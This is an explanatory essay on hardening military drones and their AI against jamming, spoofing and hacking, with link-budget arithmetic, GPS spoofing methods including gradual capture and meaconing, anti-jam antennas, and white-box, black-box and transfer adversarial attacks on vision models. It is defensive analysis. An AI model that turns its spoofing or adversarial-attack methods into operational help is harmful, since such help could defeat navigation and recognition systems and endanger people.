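# Hardening military AI against jamming, spoofing and hacking, and how its needs differ from those of civilian systems

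## Why an enemy changes what reliability means

Armed forces now use AI in drones that recognise vehicles, munitions that steer themselves through the last part of a flight (terminal guidance), and receivers that tell radar signals apart. An opponent will try to stop these systems from working, and may jam their radio signals, feed them false ones, disguise the objects they look for, break into their software, or take apart any that come down on its side of the front. Hardening means changing hardware, software or procedures so that a system keeps working under such attack, or at least fails safely.

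Much of the underlying technology is civilian. Military drones, for example, often use commercial chips, sensors, programs or trained models that armed forces have bought or copied. How much protection the civilian versions lack therefore matters a good deal for cost and speed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) discusses how quickly military AI will spread between countries. He writes that AI systems in the field may need hardening against electronic warfare and added safeguards against hacking and spoofing, problems he calls "of relatively less concern in the civilian world". The only reason he gives in the passage is that adversaries' efforts to hack and spoof raise the need for security, and he includes no figures. Two pages later he makes a firmer claim, that all militarily useful AI "will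 have to be hardened against hacking and spoofing". Readers could easily take "relatively less concern" to mean that civilian systems rarely need such protection. That stronger claim needs testing, and the answer may well differ between kinds of attack.

### From the scene to the action

A small reconnaissance drone, for example, has to find vehicles, recognise them and report where they are. It does this through a chain of steps that starts with the scene, which might include a road, a tree line, three trucks and the weather. A camera turns light from the scene into an array of numbers. The drone also has one radio receiver for satellite navigation, which finds position and time from satellite signals such as those of GPS or Galileo, and another for the control link, the radio connection to the operator. A trained model, a program that got its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written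 rules, turns the camera's numbers into a label and a location in the picture. Software on board or the operator then decides whether to report the truck, look again or ignore it. Finally, the drone transmits the sighting, changes course or flies home.

Each link in the chain uses only what the previous link passed on. The model's only information about the road is the pixels it receives. If the model recognises a truck correctly but the report gives a position two kilometres off, the report is wrong even though nothing in the model failed.

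An enemy can attack any point in this chain. At the scene, the enemy can put out a decoy (a false object or signal meant to pass for a real target) or cover a truck with an adversarial patch (a printed or painted pattern meant to make a vision model miss or mislabel the truck).

Attacks on receivers are part of electronic warfare, the military use of radio, radar and other electromagnetic energy to deny, deceive or damage an opponent's systems and to protect one's own. (The US joint doctrine, *JP 3-85*, switched to "electromagnetic warfare" in 2020, but the older name is still common.) Jamming drowns out a signal with stronger interference. Spoofing feeds a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. In one of the simplest forms of spoofing, which the doctrine calls meaconing, an attacker receives genuine navigation beacon signals and rebroadcasts them on the same frequency,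 so that aircraft calculate wrong bearings. Software can detect when a jammed navigation receiver stops giving a position, but a spoofed receiver can give a clean, plausible position that is wrong.

Hacking means getting unauthorised access to a system's software, data or networks in order to read, change or stop them. A hacker might alter the model on the drone, or corrupt its training data months before the flight. The enemy can also interfere with the drone's decision through the control link, either by jamming it so that the operator's orders never arrive or by imitating it to send false ones. An attack on the electronics can disrupt the drone's final action as well. *JP 3-85* lists the control modules of uncrewed aircraft among the targets that high-energy radiation can disable or destroy.

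The doctrine defines "electromagnetic hardening" narrowly, as filtering, shielding, grounding and similar ways of keeping unwanted energy out of equipment. These methods help protect receivers and circuit boards, but they don't prevent a model from mislabeling a truck because of how it is painted. To address that, hardening has to include retraining the model, adding a different kind of sensor, or giving the operator a rule about when to distrust a label.

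### Accidents, criminals and armies

A drone can lose its navigation because a connector worked loose, a thief switched on a cheap jammer, or an electronic-warfare unit targeted it. The failure may look the same from inside the drone in all three cases, but what happens next differs.

| | Accident | Crime | Military opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | None | One person's or one gang's money, mostly shop-bought equipment | A state's budget, laboratories and trained units |
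| Persistence | No aim, but faults recur at some rate | Lasts while it pays | Lasts as long as the conflict, with preparation in peacetime |
| Physical access | Wear, weather, clumsy handling | Occasional theft, or help from an insider | Routine, since lost drones fall on enemy ground |
| Willingness to break the law | Does not arise | Breaks it, but fears arrest | The victim's law carries little weight |
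| Adaptation after an encounter | None | Moves to whatever works | Studies the encounter and changes equipment and tactics |

Accidents include other people's mistakes, such as the unauthorised transmitter that made satellite navigation unreliable near Denver's airport in 2022. AIN's *FAA Revises GPS GNSS Interference Spoofing Guidance* (2026) gives this incident as an example of unintentional interference. The people who cause such faults are not waiting to see how pilots respond.

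Criminals do respond, though they use simple methods where they can. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to get past it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical methods that dominate the research literature. Attacks can still be numerous. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identities, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, as people tried to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Some wore masks and others used deepfakes.

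The law separates the last two columns of the table more sharply than technology does. In the United States, section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully or maliciously with radio communications. A ruling by the FCC, the federal radio regulator, *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026), treats even jammer testing as falling under that section. The federal government has an exemption, which a companion FCC document (2026) also mentions. A civilian operator who is jammed can therefore call on an authority that may find the transmitter and shut it down, whereas a drone unit at the front has no such help and may have to destroy the jammer itself or work around it. The equipment overlaps, however. *JP 3-85* warns that opponents also have commercial off-the-shelf systems and will use them "often without regard to legal constraints", so a drone's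 owner can infer little about who is using a jammer from the fact that it is cheap.

The most important difference is probably that an enemy adapts. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, examines cryptographic protocols, the short coded exchanges by which computers identify users. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet people kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after publication. Anderson and Needham attribute this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier contrasts secure software with ordinary reliable software, which has to survive random errors. He calls the ordinary case "Murphy's computer", after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Secure software has to survive someone who repeatedly makes things go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

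Military doctrine assumes this kind of opponent. *JP 3-85* defines electromagnetic probing as sending radiation into an adversary's devices to learn what they do. It defines reprogramming as deliberately changing electronic-warfare or target-sensing equipment, or the tactics for using it, when the other side's equipment or tactics change. It also has an entry for wartime reserve modes, ways of operating that a force keeps hidden because they help only while the opposing commander doesn't know about them. Keeping modes in reserve makes sense only if protection becomes less effective with use. A bridge that held a lorry yesterday will probably hold a similar one today, but an anti-jamming technique that worked yesterday may fail today because using it gave the enemy a chance to record and study it.

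How fast the other side learns is harder to estimate. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, puts software updates on a timescale of days to weeks. According to the paper, experience in Ukraine shows rapid software changes influencing outcomes within months. These figures describe how fast a side can change its own software, not how long any particular defence lasts.

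### What one enemy action does to the arithmetic

Suppose the drone carries three sources of navigation, and each fails on 1% of flights for reasons of its own: a bad solder joint in one, a software fault in another, a damaged antenna in the third. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the failures are independent, so that the loss of one source says nothing about the others, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

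0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million flights. Now add an enemy who has a single action that denies all three, and who takes it on 20% of missions. If the three sources are receivers for three satellite systems, one jammer can be enough, because the signals all arrive faint and in the same or neighbouring frequency bands. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.2

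That is one mission in five, and the receivers are exactly as good as before.

Keeping more careful records on each receiver doesn't correct the estimate. An engineer who logged failures in combat would find each receiver out of action on about 20.8% of flights, made up of the 20% with jamming plus 1% of the rest. Multiplying the rates for three receivers gives a 0.9% chance that all of them fail on the same flight, which is still some 22 times too low. The individual rates are right, but multiplying them assumes that the receivers fail independently, and the enemy chose an action that makes them fail together.

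The same reasoning applies to spare equipment. A fourth satellite receiver of the same kind would cut the peacetime probability of total loss a hundredfold, to one in a hundred million, but leave the wartime probability at 0.2. The fourth source could instead be one that the jammer can't affect, such as a camera that compares the ground below with a stored map. Even if the camera failed on 10% of flights, the wartime probability of total loss would drop to about 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. That estimate holds only until the enemy finds a way to blind the camera while jamming the receivers.

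Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, which lets software check each sensor against the rest. This works well when one sensor drifts. But if an enemy feeds the same false signal to three receivers, their readings will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the deception.

Civilian reliability calculations also often assume that failures are independent, and that assumption can be wrong even without an enemy. In a lecture, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2010) described the AT&T telephone failure of January 1990. A processor in one switch failed, and the switch took itself out of service to recover. When it came back, it sent its status to neighbouring switches, which triggered a bug that made their processors crash if two call attempts arrived within a hundredth of a second. Each processor had a backup, but the same trigger crashed the backup too.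 As the processors restarted, they sent out their own status messages, which spread the failure. The cause was one misplaced statement in the program. Bellovin discusses this alongside the common assumption that versions of a program written by separate teams will fail independently.

Careful civilian engineers call this common-cause failure and include a term for it in their calculations. They can estimate that term from past faults, but the 20% in the drone example depends on the enemy, who will jam more often if jamming works. The enemy also chooses when to jam, so an average of 20% might mean weeks with little jamming followed by jamming on every flight on the day of an attack.

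Suppose a recognition model misses 2% of trucks in tests. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all the trucks in a column of ten is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. But an enemy who finds a paint scheme that causes a miss will put it on all ten, and the model could then miss the whole column.

An enemy also changes what counts as a failure. A survey drone that loses its position over farmland can land and wait for its owner, but doing the same would hand a reconnaissance drone to the enemy. Sofia and colleagues argue more generally that stopping when conditions leave the tested range suits many civilian systems, while in defence inaction can itself be a mission failure, so graceful degradation (continuing with reduced function when a part fails) is often preferable. They don't claim that this divides civilian and military systems cleanly. Some systems,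 above all crewed aircraft, have to keep working whoever owns them.

### What the attacker knows

A military system's failure rate depends on the enemy, so it means little without a description of that enemy. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It states who may attack a system, what they know and what they can do. For the drone, it might describe a front-line unit with a vehicle-mounted jammer and two captured drones. The unit can transmit signals and repaint its trucks, but it can't reach the factory where the drone's AI model was trained. The same drone could be useless or adequate against a different enemy.

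Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three groups that also apply readily to the drone. An attack on availability keeps the drone from getting an answer in time. An attack on integrity gives it a wrong answer that suits the enemy. An attack on privacy, a term they use broadly, extracts information about the model or its training data, which can help the attacker prepare the other two kinds of attack.

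The attack on integrity peculiar to trained models is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the model misinterpret it. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which is meant to fool any observer, an adversarial example targets the model, and the change can be too slight for a person to notice. In the basic form, the attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for the smallest change *d* that makes the model mislabel *x* + *d*, for instance labeling a truck as a car. A small change can be enough because the model may rely on image features that mean nothing to people.

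How easily an attacker finds *d* depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Many real cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its trained values. An enemy who can't query a drone overhead may be able to query one they capture, and if they can read its memory, they can mount a white-box attack.

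Secrecy also gives a model limited protection, because an attack designed on one model often works on another, which is known as transfer. The attacker can train a substitute, develop a white-box attack on it, and then try that attack on the real target. Transfer apparently works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between labels. An army that builds its recogniser on a publicly available model makes it somewhat easier for the enemy to build a substitute.

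An attack that works in a laboratory may not hide a real truck. Vassilev and colleagues note that many of these attacks have worked only in research settings. Unlike an alteration to a digital image, a pattern on a real vehicle has to keep working as the drone's distance and angle and the light change. The attacker may also never have examined the drone's camera.

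## Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Disrupting a drone's satellite navigation takes much less knowledge of the drone than fooling its camera does. The US government publishes the format of the civilian GPS signal, including the code that each satellite sends, so that any company can build a receiver. Anyone who wants to imitate the signal can use the published format too, and jamming it requires knowing only the frequency.

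### How a receiver finds its position

A GPS satellite continuously transmits a known code and data about its orbit and clock. *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), the current official specification, defines the basic civilian code as a sequence of 1,023 chips (ones and zeros) that repeats every millisecond. *Eccentric Anomaly Rate Fix and No Cost Items*, a proposed change notice from March 2026, would amend the specification.

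The receiver generates its own copy of the code and slides it in time until it lines up with the incoming one. That gives the moment of arrival. The satellite's data gives the moment and place of departure, and since radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, the delay converts into a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and usually a little wrong, however, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

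ρᵢ = |sᵢ − r| + c·b

where sᵢ is the satellite's position, r the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the clock error. The position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them.

The signals are extremely weak on arrival because the satellites orbit some 20,000 km up and each spreads its power over the whole side of the Earth visible from it. The specification guarantees a minimum of −158.5 dBW, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, for the basic civilian signal at its main frequency, 1575.42 MHz. (The unit dBW measures power relative to one watt, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten.) This is a worst-case figure, for a satellite as low as 5 degrees above the horizon and an unfavourably turned antenna, so many real signals are somewhat stronger.

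At this level the signal is roughly fifty times weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise in the same band. The receiver can still find the signal by averaging. When its copy of the code lines up with the incoming one, thousands of chips add together, while the noise mostly cancels out. Jamming adds more noise than this averaging can remove.

### The jamming sum

Take a 10-watt jammer at a distance of 10 km, with a clear line of sight and simple antennas at both ends. In free space the loss along the way is

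20 log₁₀(4πd/λ) = 116.4 dB

where d is the distance and λ the wavelength, here 19 cm. Ten watts is 10 dBW, so the jamming arrives at 10 − 116.4 = −106.4 dBW. That is 52 dB above the satellite signal, or about 160,000 times stronger.

Civilian receivers withstand much less jamming. The international civil aviation standard, ICAO's Annex 10, requires aircraft GPS receivers to keep working when a steady interfering tone in the band reaches −150.5 dBW, which is only 8 dB above the guaranteed signal. Good receivers exceed this minimum. A textbook estimate is that a typical receiver can withstand a jammer about 32 dB stronger than the signal. The code's rate of about a million chips per second gives 60 dB of averaging, and the receiver needs about 28 dB of that to keep tracking. Finding the satellites is harder than tracking them, so weaker jamming is enough to stop a receiver that has just been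 switched on.

The jammer in the example exceeds this more generous limit by 20 dB. Received power falls with the square of distance, so moving ten times further away weakens the jamming by 20 dB. The 10-watt jammer would therefore reach about 100 km in free space, and every 20 dB of added protection cuts its reach to a tenth.

| Added protection | Reach of a 10-watt jammer | Power needed to jam at 10 km |
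|---|---|---|
| None | 100 km | 0.1 W |
| 20 dB | 10 km | 10 W |
| 40 dB | 1 km | 1,000 W |

The last column shows the enemy's likely response. An army can easily field a kilowatt transmitter, but the transmitter needs a vehicle and a generator and is easier to find and attack than a pocket-sized one.

Free-space calculations also overstate a jammer's range, because hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can block its signal. A drone flying at 100 metres is out of sight of most ground transmitters beyond about 40 km. At 1,000 metres the horizon is more than 100 km away, so climbing for a better view also exposes the drone to more jammers.

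### Three ways to spoof a receiver

Spoofing takes far less power than jamming because the false signal only has to be a little stronger than the real one. But spoofing requires more skill.

In the crudest form of spoofing, the attacker broadcasts signals for a false position without matching them to those the receiver is already tracking. The receiver often loses the real signals first, as it would under jamming, and then locks onto the false ones when it searches again. The position it calculates may jump by tens of kilometres. Software can easily reject such a jump, since a drone flying at 30 metres a second can't have covered the distance. The drone then has no satellite position, so the attack still has the same effect as jamming. Without that check, the autopilot steers for its next waypoint from the wrong starting point. A civilian drone programmed to stay away from airports may land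 if the false position is at one.

Replaying real signals, or meaconing, exploits the clock term in the equation. Every signal reaches the drone through the attacker's antenna, and the trip from that antenna to the drone adds the same delay to all of them. The receiver treats this common delay as an error in its own clock, so every receiver captured by the same repeater calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. A moving drone's autopilot therefore registers the drone as stationary, or as moving with the attacker's antenna. The attacker can repeat signals without decrypting them, so meaconing can work on encrypted signals too.

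Gradual capture is the hardest form of spoofing to carry out and to notice. The false signal starts out aligned with the real one, becomes slightly stronger, and then drifts away while the receiver continues to track it, so the reported position never jumps. If the reported position drifts east at one metre per second, the autopilot steers the drone west, as it would to correct for wind. After ten minutes the drone is 600 metres off course, while its display shows it on the planned line. A reconnaissance drone would then report trucks in the wrong place, and a munition steering by coordinates would miss. To align the signals, the attacker has to know the drone's position and speed quite precisely, which is easier with a slow drone on a predictable route than with one that manoeuvres.

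### Antennas that cancel a jammer

A jammer and the satellites are usually in different directions. Unlike a single simple antenna, a controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) can use this difference to suppress jamming. It has several elements, typically about half a wavelength (9.5 cm) apart, and a radio wave reaches them at slightly different times depending on its direction. With two elements, the electronics can shift one output until the jamming in both matches, then subtract one from the other to cancel the jamming. A satellite signal from another direction has a different offset between the elements, so most of it remains.

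An antenna with N elements can cancel interference from N − 1 directions, because the electronics can adjust N outputs but must use one adjustment to keep the total from being zero. *From Shahed to Geran*, an analysis of Russia's attack drones by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same rule for Russian antennas, with four elements able to resist three sources of interference and eight able to resist seven.

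The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the US rules on arms exports, give a sense of how deep the cancellation can be. They set thresholds for advanced antennas at 20 dB in one entry and 35 dB in another, with the antenna adapting in under a millisecond. These thresholds are legal limits, not test results. In the jamming calculation, 35 dB of cancellation would cut the 10-watt jammer's reach from 100 km to 1.8 km.

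These antennas also help against spoofing. Real satellite signals come from all over the sky, whereas false ones from a single transmitter come from one direction, and an array can measure the difference. This test also works on replayed signals, which encryption alone doesn't stop. An attacker could place several transmitters around the drone, but coordinating them is much harder than using one.

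GPS World's *First Fix* calls controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) "the single most effective counter" to jamming and spoofing. The RNTF's *US ITAR excluding CRPA antennas for PNT* (2025), from a foundation that campaigns for more robust navigation, also favours them but warns that they are "not a silver bullet". An enemy can use more jammers than the antenna can cancel. Cancelling a jammer also weakens signals from satellites in nearby directions, and a small array does this across a wide patch of sky.

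Size also limits antenna arrays. A square of sixteen elements at half-wavelength spacing is nearly 40 cm across, and each element needs its own receiving channel, which adds weight, cost and power use. That is acceptable on an attack drone with a 2.5-metre wingspan, but a small quadcopter has room for a few elements at most.

### From four elements to sixteen

Russia's Geran drones, developed from the Iranian Shahed, show what happens to this defence when both sides keep adapting. CSIS traces the following antennas:

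| Period | Antenna on the Geran | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Iranian Nasir | 4 |
| Mid-2023 | Russian Kometa-M4 | 4 |
| January 2025 | Chinese, in a circle | 8 |
| March 2025 | Chinese, in two rings | 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Chinese, four by four | 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Russian Kometa-M8 and Kometa-M12 | 8 and 12 |
| End of 2025 | Russian Kometa-M16, in three rows | 16 |

The sequence is irregular because two factories with different suppliers were solving the same problem. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined one drone with the resulting mix of parts, a new MS-series model shot down in Sumy Oblast in June 2025. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported that the drone carried an improved eight-channel, jam-resistant Nasir receiver, an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson computer for recognising targets.

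Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* draws on the same agency's analysis of drone MS001 and describes a four-element antenna. The "four-element" and "eight-channel" descriptions may refer to the same equipment, since four elements that each receive two frequency bands would need eight channels. Neither article includes this explanation, and the term "eight-channel" alone does not establish that the drone could cancel seven jammers.

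More elements don't help much if the design is poor. Other Russian weapons were using an eight-element antenna, the Kometa-R8, by March 2024. CSIS cites what appears to be a Russian technical report, shared on Telegram by a Ukrainian analyst, which attributes Ukraine's high interception rate to a flaw in this antenna. The R8 apparently consisted of two four-element modules side by side, and the report recommended a single circle of eight elements instead. If the modules worked separately, each could have cancelled jamming from only three directions. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May, but this is weak evidence about the antenna because it isn't clear that Gerans carried the R8.

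There is reason to doubt that sixteen-element antennas solved the jamming problem. In early 2026, after the larger arrays had entered service, a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Geran drones launched in some night attacks. The claim comes from one side and describes its more successful nights, and some of those drones may have had older antennas. Still, it suggests that an antenna that performs very well against one jammer can be much less effective against many jammers spread across a country.

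### Export rules on anti-jam antennas

Until September 2025 the United States treated many controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) as munitions. The State Department then removed CRPAs designed for navigation and timing from its Munitions List, effective 15 September. It also excluded satellite-navigation anti-jam and anti-spoofing systems from a broad entry on counter-jamming equipment. Its stated aim was to make civil navigation more resilient. One commenter pointed out that an earlier draft would still have covered antennas that measure the direction of real and spoofed signals, and the department agreed to exclude those too.

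The US Munitions List still covers controlled reception pattern antennas (CRPAs) made for purposes other than navigation and timing, and GPS receivers designed to decrypt the military signals. The law firm K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025) notes that a separate entry still covers certain anti-jam systems that give a critical military or intelligence advantage.

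The released antennas are still subject to export rules. GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list* explains that they move to the Commerce Department's less restrictive regime for goods with both civilian and military uses. A notice from the department's export bureau, BIS (2018), lists a separate entry in that regime for satellite-navigation receivers with adaptive antennas.

RNTF argues that years of strict US controls cost American manufacturers business and left many users more vulnerable than necessary. The Geran's antennas support part of that argument. Russia had sixteen-element Chinese arrays six months before the American rule changed, so the controls were not keeping the basic technology from Russia. They may have kept the best American designs from it, which is presumably why some controls remain.

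### Encrypted and authenticated signals

GPS satellites also transmit signals for military users. The older one uses a code that repeats every seven days and has ten times the civilian chip rate. In normal military operation, an encrypted version called the Y-code replaces it. An attacker without the key can't generate the Y-code and so can't invent a false signal that the receiver will accept.

Encryption protects much less against jamming than against spoofing. The encrypted signal's faster code adds 10 dB of averaging, but *IS-GPS-200N* specifies a minimum power 3 dB lower for this signal than for the civilian one. The net gain of about 7 dB cuts a jammer's range by a little more than half.

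The newer military signal, M-code, is meant to resist jamming and spoofing better. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026) at one point describes the receivers as "jam- and spoof-proof". That is too strong, because a powerful enough jammer can overwhelm any radio receiver, and encryption doesn't prevent an attacker from replaying genuine signals. Elsewhere the article uses the more accurate word "resistant".

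Getting the receivers into service has taken decades. Development of M-code began in 1999, the first satellite able to broadcast it launched in 2005, and the Pentagon originally hoped to begin using it in 2009. The satellites are no longer the main obstacle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System* lists 31 in the constellation, only six of them from the generation that predates M-code. The next generation, GPS IIIF, will broadcast a stronger version of the signal, and its first launch could come in 2028.

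The US armed forces are short of M-code receivers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has estimated that they could need up to a million, for some 700 types of weapon system. By July 2026, according to Breaking Defense, the responsible Army office had fielded nearly 4,000 and planned to field another 2,000 by the end of September. In 2024, GAO reported that the Navy planned to finish testing its receiver in fiscal 2025. The Navy now plans to finish in fiscal 2027, partly because it has to free up a destroyer for the tests. The Air Force expects the receivers for its F-16 and F-22 fighters to be ready to install in fiscal 2028.

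SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment at 2049 or later. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted a GAO warning of a possible supply gap, because manufacturers could no longer produce some of the older receiver cards and the replacements were late.

There is little public evidence on how well the new receivers resist jamming. The first aircraft used to test them was the Gray Eagle, a large Army drone. Those tests ended in September 2025, and in *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, promised a classified report. The receiver initially fell short of its accuracy requirement on the Gray Eagle, but the Army judged the accuracy good enough for its purposes and got the requirement changed. That may well have been sensible, but it doesn't show how well the receiver resists jamming.

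Most small drones will not use the encrypted M-code signal. The Army plans to fit M-code to only one uncrewed aircraft, the Gray Eagle, and an Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that limits on size, weight and power mean smaller ones "require other solutions". A receiver that decrypts the signal also has to hold a key, which the makers of small drones would have to protect from an enemy who captured a receiver and examined it.

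Civilian authentication avoids that problem. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, opened a free authentication service called OSNMA in July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, calculated from the data and a key that is still secret. About 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, using a public key stored in advance, and then recalculates the tag to see whether it matches. The receiver accepts only data that arrived before the key's release, so an attacker who learns the key from the broadcast can't use it to forge data. Receivers store no secret keys, so an attacker can't get one by capturing a receiver.

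The method adds a delay, and the receiver needs a roughly correct clock that doesn't depend on the signals being checked. More importantly, OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. An attacker can therefore defeat the check by replaying genuine signals quickly enough. OSNMA also does not help against jamming. It does give a drone a cheap way to reject crude forgeries, and the basic civilian GPS signal offers nothing equivalent.

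### Inertial sensors and drift

An inertial unit uses no outside signals, so radio jamming and spoofing cannot affect its measurements. Its accelerometers measure changes in speed and its gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get speed, then the speeds to get the distance travelled from the last known position.

The weakness of inertial navigation is that small errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount a, the position error after time t is ½at². A gyroscope that drifts at a rate ω eventually causes a larger position error, about gωt³/6, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This happens because the software gradually gets the drone's tilt wrong and mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. The following figures assume an accelerometer error of a thousandth of g and a gyroscope drift of 10 degrees per hour, both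 plausible for a small, cheap unit.

| Time without satellites | Error from the accelerometer | Error from the gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

Inertial sensors can estimate position without a satellite signal, but their errors grow over time. This matters little for a munition that loses the signal ten seconds before impact, but a small drone that loses it for ten minutes can no longer determine its position accurately. The inertial units in airliners drift by only about a mile per hour, but they are far too heavy and expensive for a small drone.

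Inertial sensors are much more useful when combined with a good antenna. An unprotected Geran flying straight over the 10-watt jammer at its top speed of about 240 km/h would spend 50 minutes within the jammer's 100 km reach, far longer than a cheap inertial unit can keep an accurate position. With 35 dB of cancellation from the antenna, the reach shrinks to 1.8 km and the crossing takes less than a minute, during which the position drifts by perhaps 25 metres. The drone then picks up the satellites again and corrects its position. Defenders can prevent this by placing jammers close enough together to leave no gap in coverage.

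Spoofing can corrupt the inertial estimate, because navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct inertial drift. If an attacker shifts the satellite position slowly enough, the software treats the growing difference as ordinary drift and corrects the inertial estimate to match the false signal. A better inertial unit drifts less, so the attacker must shift the position more slowly to avoid detection. Even a slow shift adds up over a flight of several hours, so a long-range drone needs another outside reference, such as a map-matching camera.

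## Losing the control link and moving recognition on board

Good navigation can bring a drone to the right area, but the drone needs more than a position to hit a moving truck there. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which an operator steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The operator sends commands and receives the video by radio, and losing either one usually ends the mission.

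### Why the link fails near the target

At the drone's receiver, a jammer competes with the operator's transmitter. In free space and with similar antennas, the jamming is stronger than the commands by a factor of

(P_J / P_O) × (d_O / d_J)²

where P_J and P_O are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and d_J and d_O are their distances from the drone. Suppose the target is 10 km from the operator and has a jammer of equal power beside it. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at the same strength. When it is 250 metres from the target, the jamming is about 1,500 times stronger than the commands.

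The link may also fade without any jamming, because an attacking drone descends and terrain can then block the signal. Even over flat ground, a drone at 5 metres has no line of sight to a ground-level transmitter more than about 9 km away.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two types of Russian jammer. Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment, while larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

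### Hopping, relays and fibre

One remedy is frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver jump between channels in a secret order they share. A jammer that can't follow the jumps has to spread its power over all the channels. With 50 channels, each gets a fiftieth of the power, which cuts the jammer's range to about a seventh. Video is harder to protect this way because it needs wide channels, and fewer of them fit into the band.

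The X2, a drone from the American manufacturer Skydio, used fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected battlefields were places like Iraq and Afghanistan and jamming was rare. Those requirements didn't cover jamming, so meeting them didn't prepare the X2 for it.

Shield AI's V-BAT, a larger American drone, did better. In 2024 it passed a test in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 km into contested territory and located an air-defence battery. V-BATs sent to Ukraine that summer relied on frequency hopping and stronger radio links. The aircraft in the demonstration also carried software for navigating without satellites, so it isn't clear how much the radio contributed to the result.

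A relay, often a second drone carrying a repeater, can pass signals over a hill and shorten the last hop. Moving the transmitter from 10 km away to 2 km makes the commands 25 times stronger and cuts the jammer's radius to a fifth. But relays are not always available, and the enemy can attack them. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes a Russian unit, Rubicon, that strikes the antennas and satellite terminals behind Ukrainian drone operations. (Bondar also wrote the 2025 CSIS study.)

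Optical fibre replaces the radio link. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, and the operator keeps full control until impact. In *Eyewitness to war*, a series of first-hand reports from the Ukrainian front, Schwennesen says fibre drones make up a substantial and growing share of the drones that deliver munitions.

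The cable uses up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and it has become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their fibre from China.

### Handing the final approach to a computer

The remaining option is to let the link fail and have a computer on the drone finish the flight. CSIS describes how this works in the VGI-9, which manufacturers call one of the most widely used systems of its kind. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the drone enters a jammed zone early, a cruise-control mode can hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the zone. Once the pilot finds and marks a target in the video, a program called a tracker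 takes over.

The tracker stores the appearance of the marked patch and looks for the best match in each new image. The flight computer then steers towards the patch's new position. Both steps run on board, so the approach continues if the link drops. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that does the same job, with a camera and a small computer, for $50 to $100.

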